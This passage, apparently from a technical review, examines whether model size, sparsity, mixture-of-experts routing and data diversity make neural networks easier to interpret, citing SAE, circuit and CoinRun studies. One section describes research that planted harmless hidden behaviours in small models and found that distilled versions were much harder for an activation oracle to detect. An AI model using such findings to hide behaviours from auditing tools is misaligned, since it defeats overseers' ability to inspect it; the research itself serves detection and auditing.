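They chose this comparison because the more common one is flattering. The common one measures how much of the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. The same dictionary scores 98.2% by that measure, but almost any reconstruction would score well because zeroing the layer wrecks the model. The comparison with a smaller training budget gives a better idea of what the SAE loses.

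The 10% figure could understate how much of GPT-4 people understand, because language models improve slowly as their training compute grows. A model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute would still have most of its ordinary abilities. But the figure could also overstate it, because it covers only one layer. Replacing every layer in the same way would presumably hurt performance more, since each layer's errors would carry into the next. The figure also counts every feature as explained, even if nobody can say what it means.

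Gao and colleagues looked at randomly chosen passages that activated their features, which is a harder test than looking at the strongest examples. In GPT-2 small, most features still seemed interpretable. However, they report that a large fraction of feature activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond well enough to a single idea. They also found more complex features in GPT-4, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

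This is evidence about difficulty per part, but it is informal, and GPT-2 and GPT-4 differ in training data and ability as well as in size. Some of the difficulty may also come from the tool. The team lacked the resources to train the 16-million-feature SAE until it stopped improving, and they thought that better techniques and larger dictionaries might solve the problem. The features they could describe in GPT-4 were ones that specialists have names for, so this evidence doesn't suggest that the model uses concepts people lack.

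One of their other tests comes closer to measuring what a person understands. They replaced the SAE's features in GPT-2 small with values predicted from simple written patterns, put the result back into the model and recorded how well the model still predicted text. An explanation does badly if it is wrong or leaves too much out. The patterns explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could. Running the same test on every member of a model family would show directly whether people can explain a smaller share of a larger model.

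### Explaining neurons with another model

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) measured more systematically how hard individual parts, in this case single neurons, are to understand across model sizes. It used GPT-4 to explain neurons in smaller models. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given passages that activated it strongly, along with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. A simulator, also GPT-4, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a passage from the description alone. The score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a useless description scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

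The team generated and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The method also worked less well on larger models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) write in *Automated Interpretability*, their university class notes, that the scores "plummet" as the subject model grows.

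The size explanation doesn't predict this. The toy models don't clearly predict it either, because each unit in a wider layer would still represent about as many features as before.

OpenAI's tentative explanation is that later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores do fall with depth inside GPT-2, and larger models usually have more layers. A neuron near the input may respond to a particular word, whereas a later one can depend on what a whole paragraph is about, which is harder to describe briefly. If this is right, the cause could be depth itself or the more abstract work that depth allows, and we can't tell which by comparing models whose width, depth and ability grow together.

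According to OpenAI's summary, a neuron might also have no short description because it represents many concepts, or because it represents a single one that people don't understand or have no word for. One experiment suggests that the mixing of concepts matters a lot. The team started from random directions in the activations of layer 10 and adjusted them step by step to make them easier to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. So the layer has directions that GPT-4 can describe well, and its neurons mostly don't line up with them. But the search favored directions that are easy to explain, and the ones it found may cover only a small part of what the layer does.

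*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons respond to all the text that fits their explanation and to nothing else, and whether they play the causal role it implies. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident did poorly on these tests. If explanation scores fall as models get larger, the cause could therefore be a change in what the scoring method can detect as well as a change in the neurons.

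For SAE features the trend goes the other way, with scores rising as models grow, although Heap and colleagues saw the same rise in models with random weights. Gao and colleagues give another reason to distrust rising scores. They describe a feature that responds to "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that says the feature responds to every "stop" is wrong for most uses of the word. It still scores highly under the method of Bills and colleagues, which mostly rewards an explanation for covering the cases where the feature is active. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

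*SAEBench* (2025) shows the effect of dictionary size alone, within one subject model. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the automated scores generally rose, but the features did worse on a test for absorption in almost every type of SAE. Absorption happens when a general feature, such as one for words that start with S, fails to respond to a particular word because a more specific feature responds instead. A person who trusted the description of the general feature would wrongly expect it to respond to those words. Researchers who give larger models larger dictionaries should therefore expect higher scores even if the models are no easier to understand.

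### Matched dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma

A fair comparison of SAE features across model sizes needs SAEs that one team has trained the same way on every model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides such a set for Gemma 3, a family of open Google models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each of the five models has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features at every layer, and SAEs with up to about a million features at four depths. The targets for the number of active features are also the same for all five models.

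McDougall and colleagues discuss interpretability scores only for the 1-billion-parameter model. In that model, wider dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the reconstruction error but had little effect on how interpretable the features were. Rarely active features tended to score higher. The SAEs are public, so anyone can repeat these measurements on the other four models.

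Such a comparison would still require choosing whether to keep the number of features fixed or scale it with the model's width. The smaller dictionaries have about 14 features for each dimension of the 1B model's layers, but only 3 for each dimension of the 27B model's. Using the same number for both models shows how much more of the larger model the dictionary fails to explain. If the number grows with width, total work grows too, and the effect that *SAEBench* measured would confound the comparison.

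The set also shows how the cost of the tools rises with size. SAEs describe one layer at a time. To follow a computation through a network, researchers use a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features stand in for the multi-layer perceptrons and can write to many later layers. McDougall and colleagues trained these for the two smallest models only. The number of parameters in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, and the 27B model has 62 layers against 26 in the 1B model, so it has nearly six times as many pairs of layers to connect. Each connection is also longer because the layers are wider. (They reduced the computation with methods that exploit how few features are active, but still had to split the parameters across many processors.)

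### The same circuits in small and large models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits instead of single features. They looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In their analysis, a circuit consists of attention heads (which move information between tokens), multi-layer perceptrons, and the connections between these components.

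To find a circuit, they first estimated how much each connection contributed to the task. They then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when they disrupted all the others. They disrupted connections by feeding in activations from a slightly different sentence. In the example about John and Mary, they swapped the second "John" for "Mary", which changes the right answer. If a circuit still gives the original answer while the rest of the network processes the altered sentence, it contains most of what the model uses for the task.

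The size of a circuit was the number of components in it, averaged over many snapshots from training. It grew with the size of the model on all four tasks:

| Task | Example | Correlation between model size and circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Decide that John gave the drink to Mary, and not to John | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and not "is" | 0.72 |
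| Greater-than | Give a war that began in 1732 an end year later than 1732 | 0.90 |
| Gendered pronoun | Refer to Paul as "he", and not "she" | 0.60 |

This measures total work for one behaviour at a time. The correlations show a tendency but not how steep it is, and they come from very few models. The Pythia family has six sizes in this range. With six data points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the greater-than task is.

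Some growth in circuit size is also to be expected because larger models tend to have more attention heads. The smallest of these models has 48 heads and the largest has 1,024, and across the six models the number of heads has a correlation of about 0.90 with the number of parameters. A circuit that always used the same fraction of the available heads would show a trend at least as strong as the ones in the table. The number of heads doesn't follow model size exactly, since the 1-billion-parameter model has 128 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384. A better test would check whether circuit size follows the number of parameters or just the number of heads.

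The way the models solve the task changed much less. Tigges and colleagues found the same three steps in the indirect-object circuit of models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads detect that a name has appeared before. A second group uses their output to steer a third group away from the repeated name, and the third group copies the other name to the output. In the Pythia models, additional heads help at the end by making the repeated name less likely. Disabling the heads responsible for a step generally had more than 50% of the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed to it, and for the last step the figure was above 70%. The circuit differed slightly between sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacks one type of head that helps detect repeated names in the larger models.

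For these tasks, a larger model has more parts to identify, but the explanation of how it works is about the same. Once a researcher understands the algorithm in the small model, most of the remaining work in the large one is finding which heads carry out each step. This matches the prediction that size adds to the total work but doesn't change how hard each part is to understand.

Tigges and colleagues compared each circuit with the circuits for the same task at earlier points in training. The larger models tended to keep more of the same components, which made them easier to study in this respect. In the 160-million-parameter model, an attention head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens, but the model continued to perform the task. An account that names particular heads can therefore become outdated even when the algorithm stays the same.

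All four tasks are easy, and every model except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on them. This helps separate the effect of size from that of capability, but the study provides little evidence about the behaviour people want large models for. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow a wider range of algorithms, would show different trends. A case study applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, but did not compare models of different sizes.

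### Size, capability and the share of the data a model learns

The larger models in each family also predict text better, so ability could explain both the growth of the dictionaries in the GPT-4 series and the fall in neuron scores. The dictionaries may grow because a more accurate model needs to represent more about each passage.

The Pythia results give some evidence that size itself matters. The larger models have larger circuits but perform about as well on the tasks as the smaller ones, so better task performance doesn't explain the difference. If general ability made circuits larger, they should tend to grow during training after the model has learned the task. In snapshots from training, Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes sometimes stayed stable and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern. This suggests that the number of components in a circuit depends more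 on the model's size than on its ability, at least for tasks this simple.

Nothing comparable exists for features. One could train SAEs with the same settings on successive snapshots of one model and see whether reaching a given error takes a larger dictionary as the model improves. One could also compare networks of similar ability but different numbers of working parameters, for example by training some with most of their weights fixed at zero.

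Whether these studies hold breadth fixed also depends on whether breadth means the range of the training data or the range of what a model learns from it. The models in a family train on the same kind of text, but they don't learn the same amount from it. Tigges and colleagues connect their results to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. On that theory, a small model and a large one both learn to match verbs to subjects, but only the large one learns rarer material, such as the algebraic rings that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4.

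If this is right, size and breadth are not independent causes. A larger model needs a bigger dictionary partly because the corpus still has more for it to learn, as in the toy networks. One could test this by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues on a family of models trained on narrow data, such as the moves of a single game. If the number of parameters alone drives dictionary growth, the dictionaries should keep growing with the models, as they did in the GPT-4 series. If breadth is also necessary, the growth should level off once the models have learned nearly everything useful in the data.

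## Models of similar ability built or trained differently

The models in a family share a design and a training recipe but differ in size and ability. Other experiments compare models that perform about equally well, or have about the same number of parameters, but were built or trained differently. If one such model is much easier to understand than another, the difference in design or training must be part of the reason.

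### Training a model with few connections

Ordinary transformers are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every dimension of the layer's activations, so a researcher who traces a neuron backwards finds that it depends a little on almost all of its inputs.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with very few connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, and their sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They also limited the activations, but only to about 1 nonzero value in 4.

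SAEs, by contrast, leave the subject model unchanged. Gao and colleagues point out that one earlier method of building circuits from SAE features needed hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

The models learned only from Python code, so the breadth of the data was small and constant. The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model is given the start of a program and must choose between two continuations. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

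For each task, the team searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave an on/off switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the activations. Switching a node off froze it at its average activation over the training text. The team optimized the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low, then took the smallest circuit that reached a target loss. The target was usually 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then counted the circuit's edges, the nonzero weights connecting its nodes.

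The circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well, so ability doesn't explain the gap. As a check, the researchers switched off only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, and performance on the task collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

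First, two neurons in the first layer respond to the token that opens the string. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, a quote classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

Later, an attention head copies this information to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing quote. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copies a "value" from the tokens whose keys match best. In this head, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the quote classifier. The query is effectively constant, so the head always attends to the opening quote. The copied value is positive if that quote was double and negative if it was single, and its sign determines which closing quote the model predicts.

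The four components at the centre of this circuit have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task in advance. They are less optimistic about the bracket circuit, whose six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The team chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

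The explanation of the bracket circuit also predicted a mistake that the model makes, which is a harder test than describing what the nodes do. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to miss that it is inside a nested list. The complete model did make this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they solve the task in a similar way.

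### Why a larger sparse model can be easier to read

The models predicted code better when they had either more nonzero weights or wider layers. Allowing more nonzero weights while holding the total number of parameters fixed made their circuits larger, whereas widening the layers while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made their circuits smaller.

The larger model predicts better partly because it can do everything the smaller one can, by leaving its extra neurons unconnected. It also has more freedom in where to put its connections. Specifying the positions of $L_0$ nonzero weights among $N$ parameters takes roughly $L_0 \log N$ bits, so a network with ten times as many parameters has about 3.3 extra bits of choice for each nonzero weight.

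The circuits shrink because the same number of connections is spread over more neurons. If a matrix connecting 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons has 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has 10 connections on average. With 2,000 inputs, 2,000 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, the matrix has four times as many parameters, but each neuron averages only 5 connections. A neuron with fewer connections is less able to combine unrelated functions, and a person has less to trace.

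Gao and colleagues say it is an unsolved problem to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and Barez and colleagues still describe it that way. Nobody has identified a single cause, but the amount of computation is an obvious one. At a density of 1 in 1,000, a model with 30 million nonzero weights has 30 billion parameters, and the training procedure still calculates updates for all of them, including those it will set to zero. Most of a graphics processor's arithmetic capacity is also in units that work on solid blocks of numbers. For one common chip, the team cites about 989 trillion operations per second in those units, against about 60 trillion in all the others.

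A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. A team that can't increase the total number of parameters has to raise the density instead, which makes the circuits larger again. In the online comment *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team says that having to train special models is a downside, but one they accept because the circuits are so clean.

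The team partly gets around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. In one test, they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task.

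Harder tasks may also make a network harder to understand. Even in these small models, the circuits for the more complex tasks contain concepts spread over several nodes that also do other jobs. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. This is close to the capability explanation, but small models that complete Python code can't test it.

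### Are the small circuits real?

Researchers have since raised two doubts about the 16-fold figure.

A sparse network has fewer edges everywhere, so any circuit in it will have few edges even if it has just as many nodes. Zhang (2026) shows in *Sparse but Not Simpler* how misleading a low edge count can be. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then retrained it to recover accuracy. For each of 100 kinds of image, such as American alligators, Zhang then searched for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the network's decisions.

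The circuits in the pruned networks had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the original, but slightly more nodes. The average circuit in the original network contained 15.0% of the nodes, and pruning with the main method raised that share by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Some of the increase came from retraining, which slightly enlarged the circuits even in a network that had lost no weights.

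Zhang's result shows that sparse weights alone don't guarantee simpler decisions, but it doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues. Zhang's pruned networks kept 10% to 30% of their weights, compared with 0.1% for Gao and colleagues. Zhang's networks had also already learned their task as dense networks, and they didn't become wider to make up for the lost connections.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on small models trained on simple English stories, but counted nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage is not just an artefact of counting edges, though it varies with the task.

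Drori was mainly concerned with the second doubt, whether the search finds circuits that the model actually uses. One test was a nonsense task in which the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Ordinary training would not teach a model this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, which asks for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

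In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The model used the gender of the first name, since it usually got the answer right even when both names had the same gender. But in Drori's search prompts, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits from 77 successful runs of the search did that.

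These tests show that switching off most of a network can leave a part that does the task by a method the whole network doesn't use. Drori says that the fault lies in the search and that the results say little about training with sparse weights. But the 16-fold figure depends on a search of this kind, and nobody yet knows how large the gap would be with a stricter one. (Drori set inactive nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which may be more faithful.)

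Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when a single weight matters instead of searching for circuits. They set each weight in a sample to zero in turn, ran the model on a large body of text, and noted where the predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, written as short Python functions.

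The researchers tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would pass trivially. In the strictest version of the test, the rule had to pass reliably on ten new batches of text.

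| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to have a reliable rule as a weight in the other. In the sparse Python model, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in that model that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, and the rules for several of them picked out numbers with a particular number of digits.

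Most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. The rules are mostly about a token and its immediate neighbours, so a weight with a more abstract role would fail even if a person could understand it. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

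### Building human concepts into the model

Developers can also give a model a list of human concepts during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how their company did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into a library of more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator to label text with these concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens.

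The labels feed a concept module, which sits between the transformer and the layer that scores possible next tokens. The module rebuilds the transformer's final activations as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat{k}$ contains the labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ contains further concepts the model discovers during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the scoring layer is linear, the score of every possible next token also splits exactly into three contributions, and a person can see how much the labelled concepts added to each score.

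This seems to reduce ability only slightly. On standard tests, the largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, although those models had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how four scores changed across models trained with very different amounts of computation. The scores measure:

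- how accurately the module detects the labelled concepts;
- how well it keeps labelled and discovered concepts separate;
- how much of each prediction goes through concepts instead of the remainder;
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its human label.

All four improved as training computation increased. Computation depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the company fitted the two separately:

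$$m(P,D) = e \pm \left(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\right).$$

In this formula, $m$ is a score, $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $e$ is the value the score approaches with unlimited scale. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ show how quickly the score changes with $P$ and $D$. Computation alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in the scores. The separate fits explained between 62% and 94%, though some of that gain would come from having more constants to adjust.

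More parameters mainly helped the model detect the labelled concepts and keep them separate from the discovered ones. More training text mainly improved how well concepts matched their labels. The company suggests that a larger representation has more room for a big vocabulary of concepts. That is consistent with superposition, since a library of 33,000 concepts keeps at least part of the feature list fixed as the layers widen.

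Guide Labs made these measurements itself, and it describes them as tests of the specific interface it trained its models to provide. They show that a model can learn to use a human vocabulary better as it grows, but not that its internals become easier to understand. The module shows how concepts turn into the next token, but the transformer underneath still computes which concepts apply using ordinary dense layers. The labelled library can't include a concept that people have no word for, so the scores provide little evidence about the capability explanation.

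The separate fits also do not distinguish the effect of size from that of ability, so the improvement attributed to parameters in the formula could partly reflect greater ability. The fits do rule out a general law that more parameters make every measure of interpretability worse.

### Using only some of the parameters at a time

Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in another way. Each layer has many smaller multi-layer perceptrons, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nearly all the weights are nonzero, but the model uses only some of them for each token. Developers use this design mainly because it gives them a large model that takes only as much compute to run as a smaller one.

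In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that units in toy mixture-of-experts models were more likely to represent a single feature when the router used a smaller share of the experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in 12 real language models. They trained probes to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, using only a few neurons at a time. If a probe can recognise a concept from one neuron, the concept isn't spread across many neurons.

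Single neurons in the experts did much better than those in dense models with a similar number of active parameters, and often came close to the best possible score. The advantage was larger when the router was more selective. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B come from the same developer and have about 7 billion parameters each, but OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about 1 billion of them to process each token. Its neurons were clearly easier to interpret than OLMo-7B's. Total parameter count can't explain this difference, which Herbst and colleagues attribute to sparse routing.

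The comparison may favour the experts somewhat. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and, in the mixture models, any expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, so they could search 6,144 experts for a clean neuron, whereas a dense model has only one candidate per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. It is easier to distinguish types of code in an expert that receives mostly code than in a layer that receives everything. Herbst and colleagues treat this filtering as part of how experts work, which is reasonable, but it means that some of the clarity comes from the router.

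The group also used language models to label whole experts and test the labels. Many experts specialised in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar specialisation with a different method. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature.

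Although the router chose 8 experts for every token, for 85% to 93% of the features only one or two experts each supplied at least a fifth of the activation. In the middle layer of the three, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, while the router gave its top expert an average weight of only 23%. So the concentration isn't just a result of the router weighting some experts more heavily. One expert specialised in Java, another in web page code, and another in geography and weather.

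Labels like these help a researcher decide where to look, but they leave out most of the detail. At that middle layer, each expert was a main contributor to more than 9,000 features on average. Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model, so their results don't show how much more orderly it is than a dense model would be.

### The same behaviour, learned in different ways

Two models can have the same design, size and behaviour and still differ in how easy they are to understand. Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in some unusual way. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to produce the same behaviour and compared the results.

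Researchers trained language models with about 1 billion parameters to show three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They made seven versions for each behaviour. Six came from three kinds of training data, each used with and without unrelated material: example conversations, invented documents that mentioned the behaviour, and pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. For the seventh, they mixed the planted behaviour into the model's original training on pairs of answers, which is closer to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit. They repeated the experiment with a second base model from another developer.

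A behaviour is easier to detect in a model that displays it more often, so the team adjusted the training until the versions displayed it about equally often. Nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the reference version's rate.

Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The team used it to examine how the altered model's activations differed from the original's on unrelated prompts. A second language model, which hadn't been told what behaviour the team had planted, tried to name it from the oracle's answers.

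The success rate varied widely between versions that behaved alike. No training method always produced the version that was easiest to read, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The version with integrated training was usually the hardest or second hardest to read with the oracle. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, so the gaps between methods were probably not due to chance alone, although the team tested this on only one behaviour.

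The largest drop came from distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns from the outputs of a teacher model that already has the behaviour. The oracle's average success rate was 41.1% for directly trained models and 16.3% for distilled ones. When the teacher had learned from pairs of answers, the rate for its students was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may carry traces of the unnatural text in their training data. A student trains only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it wouldn't pick up those traces.

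Discovering a hidden behaviour is difficult in a different way from explaining what a neuron or feature does, and the best results depended on having the original model for comparison. The models were also small and the behaviours simple. But even with parameter count and visible behaviour held nearly constant, there were large differences in what the tools could recover.

The effect of adding unrelated training material also bears on breadth. In eight comparisons with the oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated material made the behaviour substantially harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and changed little in four, so diluting the training data didn't reliably hide what a model had learned.

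### Which parameters matter

In a dense model, the total number of parameters, the number of nonzero weights and the number of weights used on each token are practically the same. They differ in the sparse models used in the experiments, and none of the three explains the results by itself.

Total parameter count is the measure of size that most clearly fails to explain how hard a network is to understand. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights, and OLMoE had cleaner neurons than a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. Size could instead mean only the nonzero weights, since a zero weight needs no explanation. Circuits did grow when Gao and colleagues allowed more nonzero weights, but readability still changed with the model's width when they held that number fixed. Counting only the weights used on each token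 doesn't work either, because Herbst and colleagues matched most of their models on that number and still found clearer neurons in the experts.

The results for weight-sparse models fit better with the idea that a unit is hard to read when it has many connections and does many different jobs. Size affects this indirectly. Extra parameters help if they let the model spread its work over more units with fewer connections each, but may not if the model uses them to store more features in the same crowded way. The planted behaviours show that this explanation is incomplete, since models with the same design and size can represent the same habit in ways that are easy or hard for a given tool to detect.

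The size explanation does better at predicting total work, since ordinary dense models do seem to need larger dictionaries and circuits as they grow. Understanding all of Qwen3-30B-A3B would still mean studying about a million SAE features at each of the three layers that Zhuo and colleagues examined, however neatly its experts divide them. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard the individual parts are to understand. If the pattern in mixture-of-experts models holds, a new model with many small experts could have more parameters than an older dense one and still have neurons that are easier to read.

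## Experiments that vary how narrow the training data is

### One game, many levels

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, so researchers can choose how many different levels a network trains on. In 2020, researchers used the game to test whether more varied training data makes a network easier to understand. They trained networks of the same design on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels.

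The network receives one small image of the screen at a time, chooses an action and estimates its chance of reaching the coin. To see what drove the estimate, the team scaled the activations of a middle layer up from zero in small steps and added up how much each activation raised or lowered the estimate along the way. They summarised these contributions as 8 features, each a combination of the layer's channels, and displayed the pieces of screen that activated each feature most. In a network trained on a large variety of levels, the features responded to coins, saws, enemies moving left and so on.

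Two researchers then scored the features of every network. A feature scored well if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and its effect on the estimate made sense. For example, background scenery shouldn't change the estimated chance of success. The table averages the published figures over both networks and both researchers.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four scores |
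|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4%, 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6%, 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54%, 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75%, 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70%, 96% |

The 20% in the first row is mostly due to one researcher's generous score of 53% for a network that the other researcher scored at 9%. Without the 53%, the average for 100 levels would be 9%, and the share of readable features would stay low until somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 levels, then rise steeply.

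The team's explanation, which they called the diversity hypothesis, is that a network tends to form interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data is varied enough at that level. Colours and edges are one level, objects are a higher one, and the rules of the game are higher still.

The argument for the "only if" half is that narrow training data leads to overfitting, which Olah also suggested as a cause of his valley. A network trained on the same 100 levels can succeed by memorising them, and its features then fit little beyond those levels, so people can't describe them in general terms. In the network trained on 100 levels, the estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and the features responded to irrelevant background objects.

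The "if" half is less strict, since varied training data can't produce a readable feature for something that doesn't matter to the task. The team still expected it to hold very often in practice, because they think networks usually fail to generalise when their training data lacks variety.

The evidence about levels of abstraction comes from comparing layers. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the readable features were in the layer that locates objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the lower-level features seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements. It also has only a few simple rules, and the higher-level features mixed objects in ways the team found hard to decipher.

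One of their own results is harder to reconcile with this. They retrained the network with randomly generated graphics, which should have made its low-level features easier to interpret. But a standard technique that searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen unit still produced only featureless clouds of colour. They suggested that variety may matter only if the task requires the network to deal with it. A network that can win by detecting a few pixels does not need to learn more about the graphics.

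The team also tested whether a network used the features they had found. They edited the weights so that later layers could no longer read the saw feature. The network then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels that way, so it must have ways of detecting saws besides this feature.

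The researchers acknowledged that their scoring was subjective and noisy. They didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but could partly guess from how smoothly the estimate rose. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Size can't explain the trend, because every network had the same design. Capability is harder to rule out, because the networks with more readable features were also much better at new levels, even though all the networks finished at least 99% of the levels they had trained on. The result fits both the diversity hypothesis and the rise after the valley on Olah's curve. If overfitting is the cause, both describe the same effect.

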